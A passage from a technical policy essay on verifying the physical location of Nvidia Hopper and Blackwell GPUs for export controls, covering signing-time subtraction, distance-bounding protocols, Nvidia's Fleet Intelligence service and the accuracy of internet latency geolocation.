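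Repeating the challenge reduces the variable part, because the landmark keeps the fastest reply. How much it helps depends on how often the GPU answers at close to its best speed. If one reply in ten comes within a millisecond of the minimum, the chance that at least one of 20 replies does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to 18%, and the landmark needs about 460 replies to reach 99%. These figures assume that the replies are independent, but a busy host may be slow for minutes at a time, so spreading the challenges out is better than sending them all at once.

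A reply can be slow for ordinary reasons, such as the host's processor being busy or another program using the GPU driver. If nothing is keeping the driver loaded, the first request may also have to wait for the GPU to initialise, which can take seconds. The AI workload may slow replies less, since the security processor is separate, but that needs testing on a GPU under full load.

The fixed part is harder to handle safely, because subtracting too much makes the circle too small. A verifier should not subtract any of the host's time, because the operator controls the host and can replace it with a faster one. Leaving that time in enlarges the circle by only a few kilometres. The time inside the GPU is safer to subtract, because the security processor runs Nvidia-signed firmware that the operator can't easily rewrite.

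Even there, the minimum could change with the GPU model, the firmware version or the processor's clock speed. The attestation at least shows which firmware the GPU is running, so the verifier could keep a table of minimum times for each model and version.

A percentage safety margin also adds more distance as the response time grows. A 1% margin adds only 5 km if a GPU needs at least 5 ms to answer, but 500 km if it needs 500 ms. If a firmware update made the slower GPU 5% faster and the verifier missed the change, the verifier would subtract 25 ms too much and draw a circle whose radius is up to 2,500 km too small. Subtraction therefore works best for a GPU that answers fairly quickly.

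A tester can measure these times without a network of landmarks by connecting a computer directly to the host, so the signal travels almost no distance, and sending thousands of challenges with the GPU idle and under load. Recording when the driver passes on each request and when it receives the answer separates the host's time from the GPU's. The SPDM standard also lets the host request measurements with or without a signature. If the GPU accepts both kinds of request, the difference between their response times is roughly the time it takes to sign.

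A verifier needs the whole distribution of response times for each GPU model, not just the average. It uses the minimum to determine how much it can subtract from a measured time, and the spread to determine how many challenges it must send to avoid rejecting an honest GPU.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper GPUs can sign attestations, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't request them. When Nvidia announced the service's general release, it said the service can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper GPU, the service receives a description from software on the operator's own computer, with no signature from the GPU to confirm it.

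Hopper does have the underlying feature. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains how to verify a server with several H100s and the switch chips that connect them. The operator must first set up a protected mode, and the procedure then checks that every GPU is using it. A data center that runs its H100s normally would have to reconfigure them, which may be one reason for leaving Hopper out of a monitoring service.

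In a Reuters story carried by The Standard, an unnamed Nvidia official said the location feature would come to Blackwell first because Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or the older Ampere generation. The official did not name those features, but said the company was examining options for the older chips. Nvidia did not claim then or in its later announcement that Blackwell signs faster, and the order of release doesn't show that it does.

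Starting with Blackwell leaves out many of the GPUs that smugglers have already moved. The $13.4 million of hardware that C4ADS traced through Asia consisted of A100s, H100s and GPUs based on the AD102 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. All of these are older than Blackwell. An operator could install Fleet Intelligence on H100 servers and still have no signed evidence to show an inspector.

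But Blackwell chips are reaching China too. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Timed challenges are meant to catch almost exactly this kind of case, and Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell-generation GPUs.

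### The H100 prototype

The best evidence that Hopper GPUs could take part in a location check is a demonstration on H100s. Transformer reported that it succeeded and that its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on shared machines in a region they choose. Avellar and Grunewald also mention an H100 prototype, which they call successful but "rudimentary". Neither account names the builder, describes how the clock worked, or gives a response time or a precision.

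The demonstration therefore suggests that an H100 and ordinary rented servers are enough to carry out the exchange, which is a narrower claim than its backers sometimes make. It doesn't show how close the resulting bound came to the GPU's true position, or whether the GPU would still pass on a busy host. The cryptography would have worked even if the GPU had taken half a second to sign, but that delay would have made the distance bound useless.

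Cloud Run is of interest mainly because it could save money. Transformer points out that existing cloud servers could replace some of the dedicated landmarks that IAPS budgeted for. A shared machine may add delay, and the verifier would not know exactly which building it is in, so the circle would be somewhat larger.

The two accounts differ on how much Nvidia would have to change. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. Avellar and Grunewald's plan includes a firmware update that gives each chip a unique secret key and a limited interface for communicating with landmarks. Petrie seems closer to right about Hopper and Blackwell, because their existing attestation feature depends on such a key. A firmware update could still help if it let the GPU answer faster,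 for instance by signing outside the timed interval. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months.

A slow signature could make the location bound less precise. If the nearest probe in Alpay and Alpay's unsigned B200 test had waited another 10 ms for a signature, its bound would have grown from 79 km to 1,079 km, but the signed reply would have identified the GPU itself.

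### Fleet Intelligence

Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December that Nvidia had built location verification software and demonstrated it privately. The software, an optional update, would estimate a GPU's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It would use the GPU's confidential computing features, which suggests something close to a timed, signed challenge. An Nvidia official said the result would be "on par with what other internet-based services can provide".

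This is the only precision Nvidia claims in the report, and it includes no distance or error rate. Internet location services usually identify the right country but can be off by hundreds of kilometres. The comparison also suggests that Nvidia's method gives a location estimate rather than a distance bound. An estimate would be enough for an honest company to manage its inventory, but not to rule out that a chip is in China.

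Nvidia's public statement at the time described software that a customer installs to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of its GPUs, and didn't mention location. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could find a GPU's location. Avellar and Grunewald later wrote that Nvidia had confirmed it was developing the technology. This fairly describes what the Nvidia official told Reuters but goes further than the company's statement.

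The service became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program, called the agent, runs on each GPU server and sends readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors to Nvidia's cloud. The agent can read the machine's state but can't change its settings. Nvidia has said that the software contains no kill switch, so, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the company couldn't use it to turn off GPUs it found in China.

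The published documentation contains little about location. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the server's public IP address and each GPU's serial number among the data the agent collects, but not network delay or geographic position. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centers or countries. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new machine appears without a zone and the customer assigns one by hand, so the zone is only the operator's claim about where the machine is. Tom's Hardware incorrectly took the zones to mean that the software detects where the hardware is.

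Nvidia may still be timing replies at its own end. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page for the software, when a customer enrols a machine, the agent stores an address for obtaining the random numbers it needs for attestation. A server could record when it issued a number and when the signed evidence came back, and those two times would be enough to calculate a distance bound. The agent would not have to collect anything extra, so the list of collected data doesn't rule this out. But the user guide does not describe such a feature, and an outsider cannot tell whether Nvidia uses one.

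The result would also depend on where Nvidia's servers are. A distance bound from a server in San Francisco could never show that a GPU in Johor is outside China. Johor is about 13,600 km away and the nearest part of northeastern China only about 7,800 km, so any circle around the server large enough to contain Johor would also contain part of China. Nvidia would need a server in Southeast Asia to time the replies.

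The normal schedule isn't designed for location checks either. The agent attests each GPU once every 24 hours by default and at most once every five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. If each attestation produced one timing, collecting 20 would take 19 days on the default schedule, during which somebody could move the GPU. At the fastest setting, it would take 95 minutes, or about 38 hours for a GPU that rarely answers at its best speed and needs 460 attempts. Nvidia also lets customers request an attestation on demand, which could shorten the wait if the service allowed many requests in a row.

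### The requirement for overseas cloud providers

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence voluntary when it introduced it, but now requires some customers to use it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol before becoming official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware, which summarised the report, noted that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

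On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the service for non-US neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power). It said the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. BIS, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces the export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

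The wording matters because it describes a tool for customers to prove something about themselves. TechCrunch, cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the service gives no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled GPUs by itself. This seems to conflict with Nvidia's own description, in which the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. A plausible explanation is that Nvidia hosts the data but lets customers decide who sees it. If so, the limit comes from the terms of service rather than the technology, and Nvidia or a regulator could change it.

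Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May, covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, CBS News reported. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a single leading AI developer uses to train its systems, and Nvidia says its own cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The service can attest Blackwell GPUs but only monitors Hopper GPUs. The coverage figure doesn't separate the two, so the number of GPUs that provide signed evidence could be much lower.

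Nvidia's announcement gave neither a start date nor the method for checking location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* added that the company had not disclosed how it would enforce the rule or punish a customer that ignored it. An auditor might accept a compute zone and an IP address, both of which depend on the operator's honesty, or require replies timed from a nearby landmark. To use timed replies, the auditor would need the minimum response time and its spread for each GPU model and firmware version, and the Fleet Intelligence documentation contains neither.

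## Removing the signing time from the measurement

A GPU that takes 50 ms to sign its reply adds 5,000 km to the distance bound at fibre speed. A verifier could subtract the GPU's shortest possible response time. This works with the signatures that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already produce, but someone has to establish that time correctly. Alternatively, the landmark could time a much quicker exchange and let the GPU sign afterwards. This makes the signing time irrelevant but probably needs new firmware.

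### Subtracting a minimum response time

The subtraction is safe only if the GPU can never answer in less than the time subtracted. Suppose a verifier tests one GPU model, never sees an answer in less than 50 ms, and subtracts 50 ms from every round trip. If an operator then finds a configuration that answers in 40 ms, the verifier subtracts 10 ms too much. At fibre speed, this can make the GPU appear up to 10 × 100 = 1,000 km nearer than it is, or 1,500 km nearer at vacuum speed.

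That would be enough to defeat the test in Singapore. If a GPU on the south coast of Hainan, 1,970 km away, took 40 ms to sign, its response would arrive after 59.7 ms, including 19.7 ms for the round trip over straight fibre. After subtracting 50 ms, the verifier would put the GPU within 970 km of Singapore and wrongly rule out China. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, so an error of 6 ms there could make a GPU in Qingdao appear to be next to the landmark.

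Subtracting too little is safe, and the resulting radius is sometimes still small enough to be useful. If the verifier subtracts 40 ms in Johor and an honest GPU takes 50 ms to sign, the remaining 10 ms and the 0.3 ms journey give a radius of about 1,545 km at vacuum speed, which still excludes Hainan.

The minimum signing time has to hold for any device that has the GPU's attestation key, not just the GPU. An ordinary server with a copy of the key could sign in about a millisecond and appear 4,900 km closer to the landmark than it is, although someone with a copied key could just put it on a computer beside the landmark.

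Timing-based attestation, an older technique, depends on a similar assumption. A computer calculates a checksum of its own software, and the verifier treats a late answer as a sign of tampering, because malware needs extra steps to hide itself. In slides on the technique, MITRE (2012) assumed that the verifier knows the computer's hardware and that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program. A faster version would give malware time to hide, just as faster signing would let a GPU be farther away and still answer on time.

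MITRE's *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* reports detecting attacks that added an average of 1.7% to the running time, across six hops of a company network. For a 50 ms signature, 1.7% is 0.85 ms, enough time for a signal to travel 85 km through fibre and back. That would be precise enough to tell most countries apart, but delays usually vary much less on a company network than on the internet.

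A verifier that only has to tell Malaysia from China can tolerate a timing error of a few milliseconds. Security researchers have nonetheless tended to be sceptical of timing signatures. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) argues that signing times vary too much for distance bounding, which tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds, about a million times smaller. This is a good objection if the aim is to show that a security chip is inside the computer on your desk. *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding among groups of devices, associates a processing time of under a nanosecond with an accuracy of 15 cm.

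### How to establish the minimum

Nvidia is best placed to find the minimum signing time, because it designed the processor and wrote the firmware. It would have to test every firmware version that the GPU still accepts, including old ones, since an operator could choose the fastest. It would also have to test an idle GPU at the highest clock speed the hardware can reach, even if the normal setting is lower.

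Testing alone can't prove that a faster reply is impossible. If a million test replies all take at least 50 ms, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million would be faster under the same conditions. That limit doesn't apply to other conditions, and the operator is free to look for some that make replies faster.

The processor's design would give a better minimum signing time. If signing needs at least 20 million clock cycles and the processor can't run faster than 400 MHz, signing takes at least 50 ms. At 500 MHz it could take only 40 ms, so a 25% increase in clock speed would account for the whole 1,000 km error above. The verifier therefore needs a guaranteed maximum clock speed. Otherwise it has to assume the fastest speed at which the processor could still work, and subtract less time from the measurement.

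Nvidia could also change the firmware so that the GPU always replies a fixed time after a request, say 60 ms. The delay would then be almost the same whatever the load, so the verifier could subtract nearly all of it. But the GPU would have to measure the 60 ms with a clock that the operator can't speed up.

Researchers have tried timing limits on other security chips. In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) tried to detect an impostor computer that forwards challenges to a genuine one. They timed how long a computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, took to sign a statement. *simTPM* (2019), which puts a TPM on a phone's SIM card, considers a limit of 721 microseconds for a signed reply from the phone's startup code. It lists interrupts and cache and memory delays among the things that make reply times vary. A signal in optical fibre could travel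 72 km and back in 721 microseconds, so a variation of that size would hardly matter for export controls.

### Timing single bits and signing later

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, avoided the problem by moving the signature out of the timed exchange. They had presented the protocol at a cryptography conference in 1993. With a GPU and a landmark it would work like this:

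1. The GPU chooses n secret random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to them. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it hides the bits, but the GPU can't change them later.
2. The landmark chooses n random bits of its own, which will be the challenges.
3. The landmark sends its first bit and starts its clock. The GPU compares it with its own first secret bit and immediately replies 0 if they are the same or 1 if they differ. The landmark stops its clock.
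4. They repeat this for all n bits.
5. The GPU opens the commitment and signs the transcript, which contains every challenge and every reply.
6. The landmark checks the signature, the commitment and the replies, and calculates the distance from the recorded times.

The signature can take a second without affecting the bound, because the landmark has already stopped timing. During the timed part, the GPU only has to compare two bits.

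If the GPU is in China and the operator has put a computer near the landmark to answer for it, that computer has to reply before a challenge could reach China and come back. It could send the GPU a guessed challenge early, work out the secret bit from the GPU's reply, and then always answer the landmark correctly. But whenever the guess was wrong, the challenge in the GPU's signed transcript wouldn't match the one the landmark sent, and the landmark would reject the transcript.

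The chance of guessing every challenge in n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 1,024 for 10 rounds, about one in a million for 20, and about one in a trillion for 40. The commitment prevents a different attack, in which a dishonest device sends random replies early and then chooses secret bits to match them.

Brands and Chaum had the verifier use the slowest of the n replies, because anyone can guess a single bit correctly half the time, so one fast reply is weak evidence. On the internet, however, one moment of congestion would spoil the measurement. The landmark could instead ignore slow replies, as long as all the answers are correct and at least 20 are fast. The chance of cheating successfully would still be about one in a million.

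*Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* says that the rapid exchange is feasible with one-bit messages, a dedicated channel such as a wire, and no computation beyond simple logic. The internet offers neither one-bit messages nor a dedicated channel, but this hardly matters at country scale. The smallest Ethernet packet, at 64 bytes, takes about half a microsecond to send at one gigabit per second, which adds only 50 metres to the bound. The landmark could put 128 challenge bits in one packet. An operator would have to guess all 128 bits to reply early, so a single fast reply would be convincing and the landmark could go back to using the fastest of many replies.

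### Short replies with a session key

A GPU that already shares a secret with the landmark can also prove its identity during the timed exchange without a slow signature. In a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, described in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), two devices that share a key exchange random numbers and use them with the key to generate two lists of secret bits. In each timed round, the verifier's challenge selects which list the next reply comes from.

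According to *Quantifying pervasive authentication* (2009), most distance-bounding protocols authenticate over an ordinary network channel and use a separate one for the timed replies, while Hancke and Kuhn's protocol does both on the timed channel. Their protocol suits a GPU, which normally reaches the landmark by a single route, but its replies are easier to guess. A relay can ask the GPU for one of the two possible reply bits in advance. Half the time this is the bit the landmark requests, and otherwise the relay can guess, so on average it succeeds in three rounds out of four. Reducing its chances to about one in a million takes 48 rounds instead of 20.

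On the internet, where a reply has room for more than one bit, a message authentication code is simpler. This is a short value calculated from a secret key and a message, which only someone with the key can produce or check. The GPU and the landmark would set up the key during an ordinary attestation:

1. The GPU and the landmark exchange fresh public values, from which each calculates the same secret. Someone who sees only the public values can't calculate it.
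2. The GPU signs an attestation that includes both public values, which ties the secret to that GPU. The landmark doesn't time this step.
3. The landmark sends a challenge and starts its clock. The GPU replies with an authentication code for the challenge, and the landmark stops its clock.
4. The landmark calculates the same code and checks that the two match. It can repeat the timed step as often as it likes.

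*WaTZ* (2022) uses a similar setup for attestation on ordinary processors, deriving one key for authentication codes and another for encryption. An authentication code typically takes thousands of clock cycles, while a signature takes hundreds of thousands or millions. At 500 MHz, 10,000 cycles take 20 microseconds, which adds 2 km to the bound at fibre speed. Moving the message from the network to the right part of the GPU would probably take longer than calculating the code.

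The landmark also knows the secret, so it could forge the GPU's replies, and an auditor who wasn't present would have to trust that it hadn't. The GPU could fix this by signing the transcript at the end of the exchange, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol. Each landmark also needs its own secret, or anyone who broke into one landmark could impersonate the GPU to all the others.

### Which part of the GPU could reply

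The security processor is the obvious candidate because it already has the attestation key, but only Nvidia could add the feature to its firmware. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also have a control processor, the GPU System Processor, which does some of the driver's work and could perhaps answer faster, but its firmware also comes from Nvidia. The GPU's main computing cores could calculate an authentication code very quickly, but they run whatever program the operator gives them, and that program could pass the secret to another machine.

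Brands and Chaum's protocol would also need new firmware, since the GPU has to commit to random bits and later sign the challenges and replies. The session-key method may need only a software update, if Nvidia's firmware would let a landmark set up a session with the GPU through the host. The SPDM standard, which the GPUs already use for attestation, supports setting up a shared secret and then exchanging authenticated messages. Nvidia's attestation tools don't appear to offer this to an outside server, so only Nvidia could say how much work this would take.

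Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development for location checks would cost less than $1 million. Their plan doesn't specify a fast reply, but it would make sense to add one in the same update, since the GPU's challenges have to go through new firmware anyway.

Confidential computing already gives the GPU session keys, but they can't prove that a reply came from the GPU. The GPU and its driver use them to encrypt the data that passes between them, so the host also has a copy. If a landmark accepted replies made with those keys, the host could answer without involving the GPU.

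### When the host holds the secret

IAPS's outline of a location system has this problem. According to the outline, most GPUs can't run the verification protocol themselves, so the host's main processor, or CPU, has to run it. The CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials. But the outline also has landmarks open an encrypted connection and time a series of pings. The timing locates the CPU if the CPU answers the pings, and it includes the signing time again if the GPU signs each one.

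Locating the host is enough for some purposes. *D-GATE* (2023) describes an earlier protocol that combined network timing with a TPM to tie stored cloud data to a particular machine and its location, and the customer cared about that machine. But a GPU is easier to separate from its host, and an export control applies to the GPU wherever the rest of the server is.

If only the host can answer quickly, the verifier needs a separate limit on the distance between the host and the GPU:

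distance to GPU ≤ distance to host + distance from host to GPU

Suppose the host answers a landmark in Singapore in 3 ms, so the host is within 300 km at fibre speed. The GPU signs a challenge from the host in 52 ms, and the verifier knows that the GPU can't sign in less than 50 ms. Subtracting 50 ms leaves 2 ms, so the GPU could be up to 200 km from the host and is within 500 km of the landmark. Without the subtraction, the limit would be 5,500 km, so timing the host has not removed the problem of the slow signature.

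Someone also has to time the connection between the host and the GPU, and the operator controls the host's clock. Running the timer in a protected part of the CPU doesn't necessarily help. Intel's SGX isolates a program from the rest of the computer but doesn't give it a secure clock, according to *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025).

Alpay and Alpay try to connect the host and the GPU with a fingerprint. Their program measures how long different parts of the GPU take to read memory, which gives a pattern that depends on the individual chip. In their test it told two Blackwell GPUs apart every time, though they were different products. They hash the fingerprint together with the network timings and argue that this prevents a relay, because another GPU couldn't reproduce the pattern.

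This claim goes further than their evidence. A hash shows that nobody has changed the record since it was made, but it would be just as valid if the timings came from a host in Malaysia and the fingerprint from a GPU in China. The GPU also can't produce the fingerprint during the timed exchange, because scanning the whole chip takes too long. In the longer tests on the B200, one scan took about 2.5 seconds, enough time for light in fibre to go around the world 12 times.

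A physical connection is more convincing. IAPS points out that newer chips can keep the CPU and GPU close together. Nvidia sells some Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on a module with its own Grace CPU, so locating the CPU would also locate the GPU if the CPU could prove that it belonged to that module. Many H100s and B200s are instead in servers with a separate CPU, so the verifier can't be sure that the GPU is near the CPU.

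### Letting the GPU start the clock

If the GPU did the timing, it could leave its own slow signature out of the measurement. The GPU would send a random number to a landmark and start its clock. The landmark would sign the number, along with its own location, and return it. The GPU would stop its clock, check the landmark's signature and calculate its maximum possible distance from the landmark. It would then sign the result.

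The landmark's signature would still be part of the timed exchange, but a modern server can produce one in about a millisecond or less. The landmark could also send the GPU its signing time afterwards, and the GPU could safely subtract it because the landmark is trusted. Without the random number, the operator could record a reply from the landmark and replay it later from near the GPU.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) include this arrangement in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal for adding a secure processor to AI chips. Its main attraction is privacy, because the GPU could contact the landmark anonymously, learn its own location, and report to the verifier only that it is in a permitted area. The GPU could also restrict itself if it failed to confirm a permitted location, but then whoever runs the landmarks could disable a GPU by refusing to answer it.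 Petrie and colleagues suggest that anonymous requests and landmarks run by several countries would make this kind of abuse harder.

The security of the measurement would then depend on the GPU's clock. If an operator made that clock run at 80% of its proper speed, the GPU would record a 50 ms round trip as 40 ms, and its estimated distance from the landmark would be up to 1,000 km too short. The landmark could detect a constantly slow clock by comparing it with its own over several minutes, but might miss one that slowed only during the measurement.

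O'Gara and colleagues suggest that some satellite-based methods may need a secure clock near the chip. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* puts one inside a tamper-resistant module, which checks signed radio signals from trusted stations. Because those signals travel only one way, the module's clock must agree with the stations' clocks, and a clock error of one millisecond causes a distance error of 300 km. A GPU that times a round trip only needs to measure a short interval correctly.

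It isn't clear whether the clocks in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are secure enough. A separate processor could supply a better clock and reply quickly to challenges. If it were sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the GPU, its distance from the GPU would also be known. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a device would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to manufacture in quantity and fit to existing chips.

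The table compares the options for Hopper and Blackwell. The precision column gives the distance that the GPU and host add to the bound, assuming signals travel at fibre speed and excluding network delay. The figures for fast replies are rough estimates because nobody seems to have published measurements.

| Method | Precision | What has to be true | Can deployed GPUs do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the signature and subtract nothing | 100 km for each millisecond of response time | The key is only in the GPU | Yes |
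| Subtract a minimum response time | 100 km for each millisecond above the minimum | Nothing with the key can answer faster than the minimum | Yes, once someone establishes the minimum |
| Brands and Chaum's protocol | Probably tens of kilometres | The GPU makes the fast replies and signs the transcript | Only with new firmware |
| Session key in the GPU | Probably tens of kilometres | The secret never leaves the GPU | Possibly with new software, more likely with new firmware |
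| Session key in the host | A few kilometres for the host, plus the limit on its distance from the GPU | The GPU is close to the host | Yes for the host, but most servers can't prove where the GPU is |
| GPU starts the measurement | Probably tens of kilometres | The operator can't slow the GPU's clock | Only with new firmware, and perhaps a secure clock |
| Secure processor sealed in with the GPU | Probably a few kilometres | Nobody can open the enclosure without destroying the secret | No, it would take two to three years to develop and fit |

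## How accurately internet delays locate a machine

Even a GPU that answered instantly would look farther from the landmark than it is, because internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route. Path inflation is the extra delay compared with a straight fibre between the same two points. It makes the circle larger, but the distance bound remains correct. Researchers have spent two decades trying to correct for path inflation, and their published errors, often under 100 km, are the main evidence that timing can distinguish one country from another. Those errors are mostly for typical, honest machines in Europe or the United States.

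### Why real routes are slow

A ping is a short message that a machine returns as soon as it arrives. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found that the median shortest ping took 3.2 times as long as light would need in a vacuum. Light's lower speed in glass explains a factor of 1.5, and path inflation explains the remaining factor of about 2.1. At 3.2 times the vacuum delay, a reply from a machine 500 km from the landmark takes 10.7 ms, compared with 5 ms over a straight fibre. A distance bound that assumes fibre speed would therefore only show that the machine is within 1,070 km.

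Part of the inflation comes from the cables, which bend around mountains, coasts and private land. The same paper compared three research networks, Internet2 and ESnet in the United States and GÉANT in Europe, and found that their cables stray from a straight line even more than roads do. The equipment along the cables adds much less delay. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) found that signals between American cities on Internet2 typically took about 2% longer than light needs to travel the known length of cable. Research networks are usually less busy than the commercial internet, but the result suggests most of the delay depends on where the cables go and which ones the traffic uses.

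Business arrangements between networks largely decide the route a packet takes. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and two providers in one city may exchange traffic only in another city or country. IAPS describes a packet that travelled from Moscow to New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km between places 7,500 km apart. If the reply came back the same way, the detour alone would add 3,550 km to the distance bound.

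Large cloud companies also have private backbones, long-distance networks that carry only their own traffic. These can be fast, but they may route a challenge through a distant exit before it reaches the GPU's provider. IAPS therefore recommends putting landmarks in data centers that connect directly to the providers that GPU operators use.

Congestion comes and goes, so the fastest of many replies usually avoids it, but a detour lengthens every reply.

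Path inflation also varies from place to place. *Round Trip Time (RTT) Delay in the Internet* (Martínez, Hernández and colleagues, 2023) compared delays around the world with the minimum possible over straight fibre. Delays had generally fallen over the previous decade, but important differences between countries remained. The effective speeds cited in *Internet Location Verification* correspond to delays of 1.5 to 3 times the straight-fibre minimum. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) found a wider range in its North American tests, where a 30 ms round trip could mean a distance of 400 to 1,500 km, or a delay of 2 to 7.5 times the minimum. A verifier would have to measure the ratio for Malaysia separately, and probably for each large provider there.

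### Fitting a line to real delays

Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, proposed a correction that later researchers still use as a benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. Each landmark pings all the other landmarks, whose positions it knows, and plots the delays against the distances.
2. It draws the straight line that comes closest to the points while staying below all of them.
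3. It pings the machine it wants to locate, and uses the line to convert the delay into a maximum distance.
4. The system finds the area where the discs from all the landmarks overlap, and takes the centre as its best guess.

The line has the form

delay = m × distance + b

so the maximum distance is (delay − b)/m. Over perfectly straight fibre, m would be 0.01 ms per kilometre and b would be zero. In practice m is usually larger, because routes wind, and b is positive if there is some delay that doesn't depend on distance, such as a slow local connection. Gueye and colleagues chose the lowest points, and not a line through the middle of the data, because the network can add delay but can't remove any.

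Suppose a landmark's line has a slope of 0.015 ms per kilometre and starts at 3 ms. A 12 ms reply then gives a maximum distance of (12 − 3)/0.015 = 600 km, half the 1,200 km given by the fibre-speed bound. However, the line describes the routes between landmarks, and an operator may have a faster route. If an operator 900 km away has a straight private fibre to a point beside the landmark, the reply takes 9 ms. The line then gives a maximum distance of 400 km, and the GPU is 500 km outside the disc.

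In the 2004 experiments by Gueye and colleagues, the median error was below 25 km in Western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. The overlapping area was about the size of Belgium or Maryland for most machines, and it contained the machine in every test. A Stanford class replicated these results in 2018. They are good evidence about ordinary machines on ordinary connections, but they don't show that the area would contain every machine outside the experiments.

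Later methods use more of the delay data. *Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) estimates a minimum distance from each landmark as well as a maximum, which turns the disc into a ring. An early version had a median error of 22 miles (35 km). The minimum helps to locate a machine whose operator is honest, but it is unsafe for a verifier because an operator can delay replies to make the machine seem farther away. Spotter (2011) replaced the separate line for each landmark with a single statistical model of how likely each distance is for a given delay.

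### Servers that locate one another

These methods assume that the landmarks are honest. Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, dropped that assumption for Nym, a privacy network of thousands of independently run servers. Each server claims a location and the others check it:

1. A shared random number decides which servers measure each other, so a dishonest operator can't choose its own accomplices.
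2. The two servers in each pair ping each other 200 times, with a fresh random number in each ping, and publish their fastest times.
3. The system averages the two times and converts the result into a distance, using a model of typical internet speeds.
4. It searches for the position that best fits all the distances, giving less weight to the noisier ones.

To choose a country, the system draws a disc for each measurement, using the speed of signals in fibre to convert the delay into a radius, and finds where the discs overlap. It then scores how well each point in the overlap fits the measurements and picks the country whose points have the highest total score.

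Kohls and Diaz first simulated 1,000 servers at random places in 15 European countries. The median error was 103 km, the average was 122 km, and the system chose the right country 92% of the time. They then tested a simpler version on the real network, where 943 European servers had enough data. The median error fell to 60 km, but the average rose to 178 km. Using 40 measuring partners for each server instead of 80 changed the median by less than half a kilometre.

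The average error was 178 km, about three times the median of 60 km, because some errors were very large. Half the servers had errors of 60 km or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 2 × 178 − 60 = 296 km. Some of this error may be due to the operators, who typed in the name of their nearest town and may sometimes have given the wrong one.

VerLoc also gives each server a confidence score, the share of its measurements that imply a plausible signal speed. About two-thirds of the European servers met the threshold for this score, and their median error was 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest. The score therefore picks out unreliable results well, but Kohls and Diaz didn't expect anyone to be cheating in this test, so most of the servers that failed were probably honest. A regulator using the same threshold would have about a third of its machines left to investigate.

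### How far a claim could be from the truth

Sheng and colleagues, who worked at the blockchain company Witness Chain, asked how far a machine could be from where its operator says it is, which is closer to the verifier's question. They call this distance the uncertainty. It is stricter than the error of a best guess because it extends to the farthest point consistent with the measurements.

The system's landmarks first measure the delays between one another. For each delay, the system finds the greatest distance that any message covered in that time or less, and joins these points into a curve that never falls. A curve can follow the data more closely than a straight line. To test a machine, every landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed location exchanges 20 packets with the machine and keeps the fastest time. The system then uses the curve to convert that time into a maximum distance between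 the landmark and the machine.

If L is that limit and a is the distance from the landmark to the claimed location, the machine could be as far from the claimed location as

R = √(L² − a² sin²α) − a cos α

where α is the direction, measured from the line that points directly away from the landmark. With a = 200 km and L = 500 km, the machine could be 300 km beyond the claimed location or 700 km back towards the landmark and past it. The system takes the smallest R from any landmark in each direction, and the uncertainty is the largest of these values.

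For the test, 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States played the part of honest machines. They couldn't run the signing program, so the landmarks timed ordinary pings. The system rejected any machine whose uncertainty was more than 1,000 km:

| Landmarks | Honest machines with an uncertainty under 100 km | Under 1,000 km | False rejections (honest machines that failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
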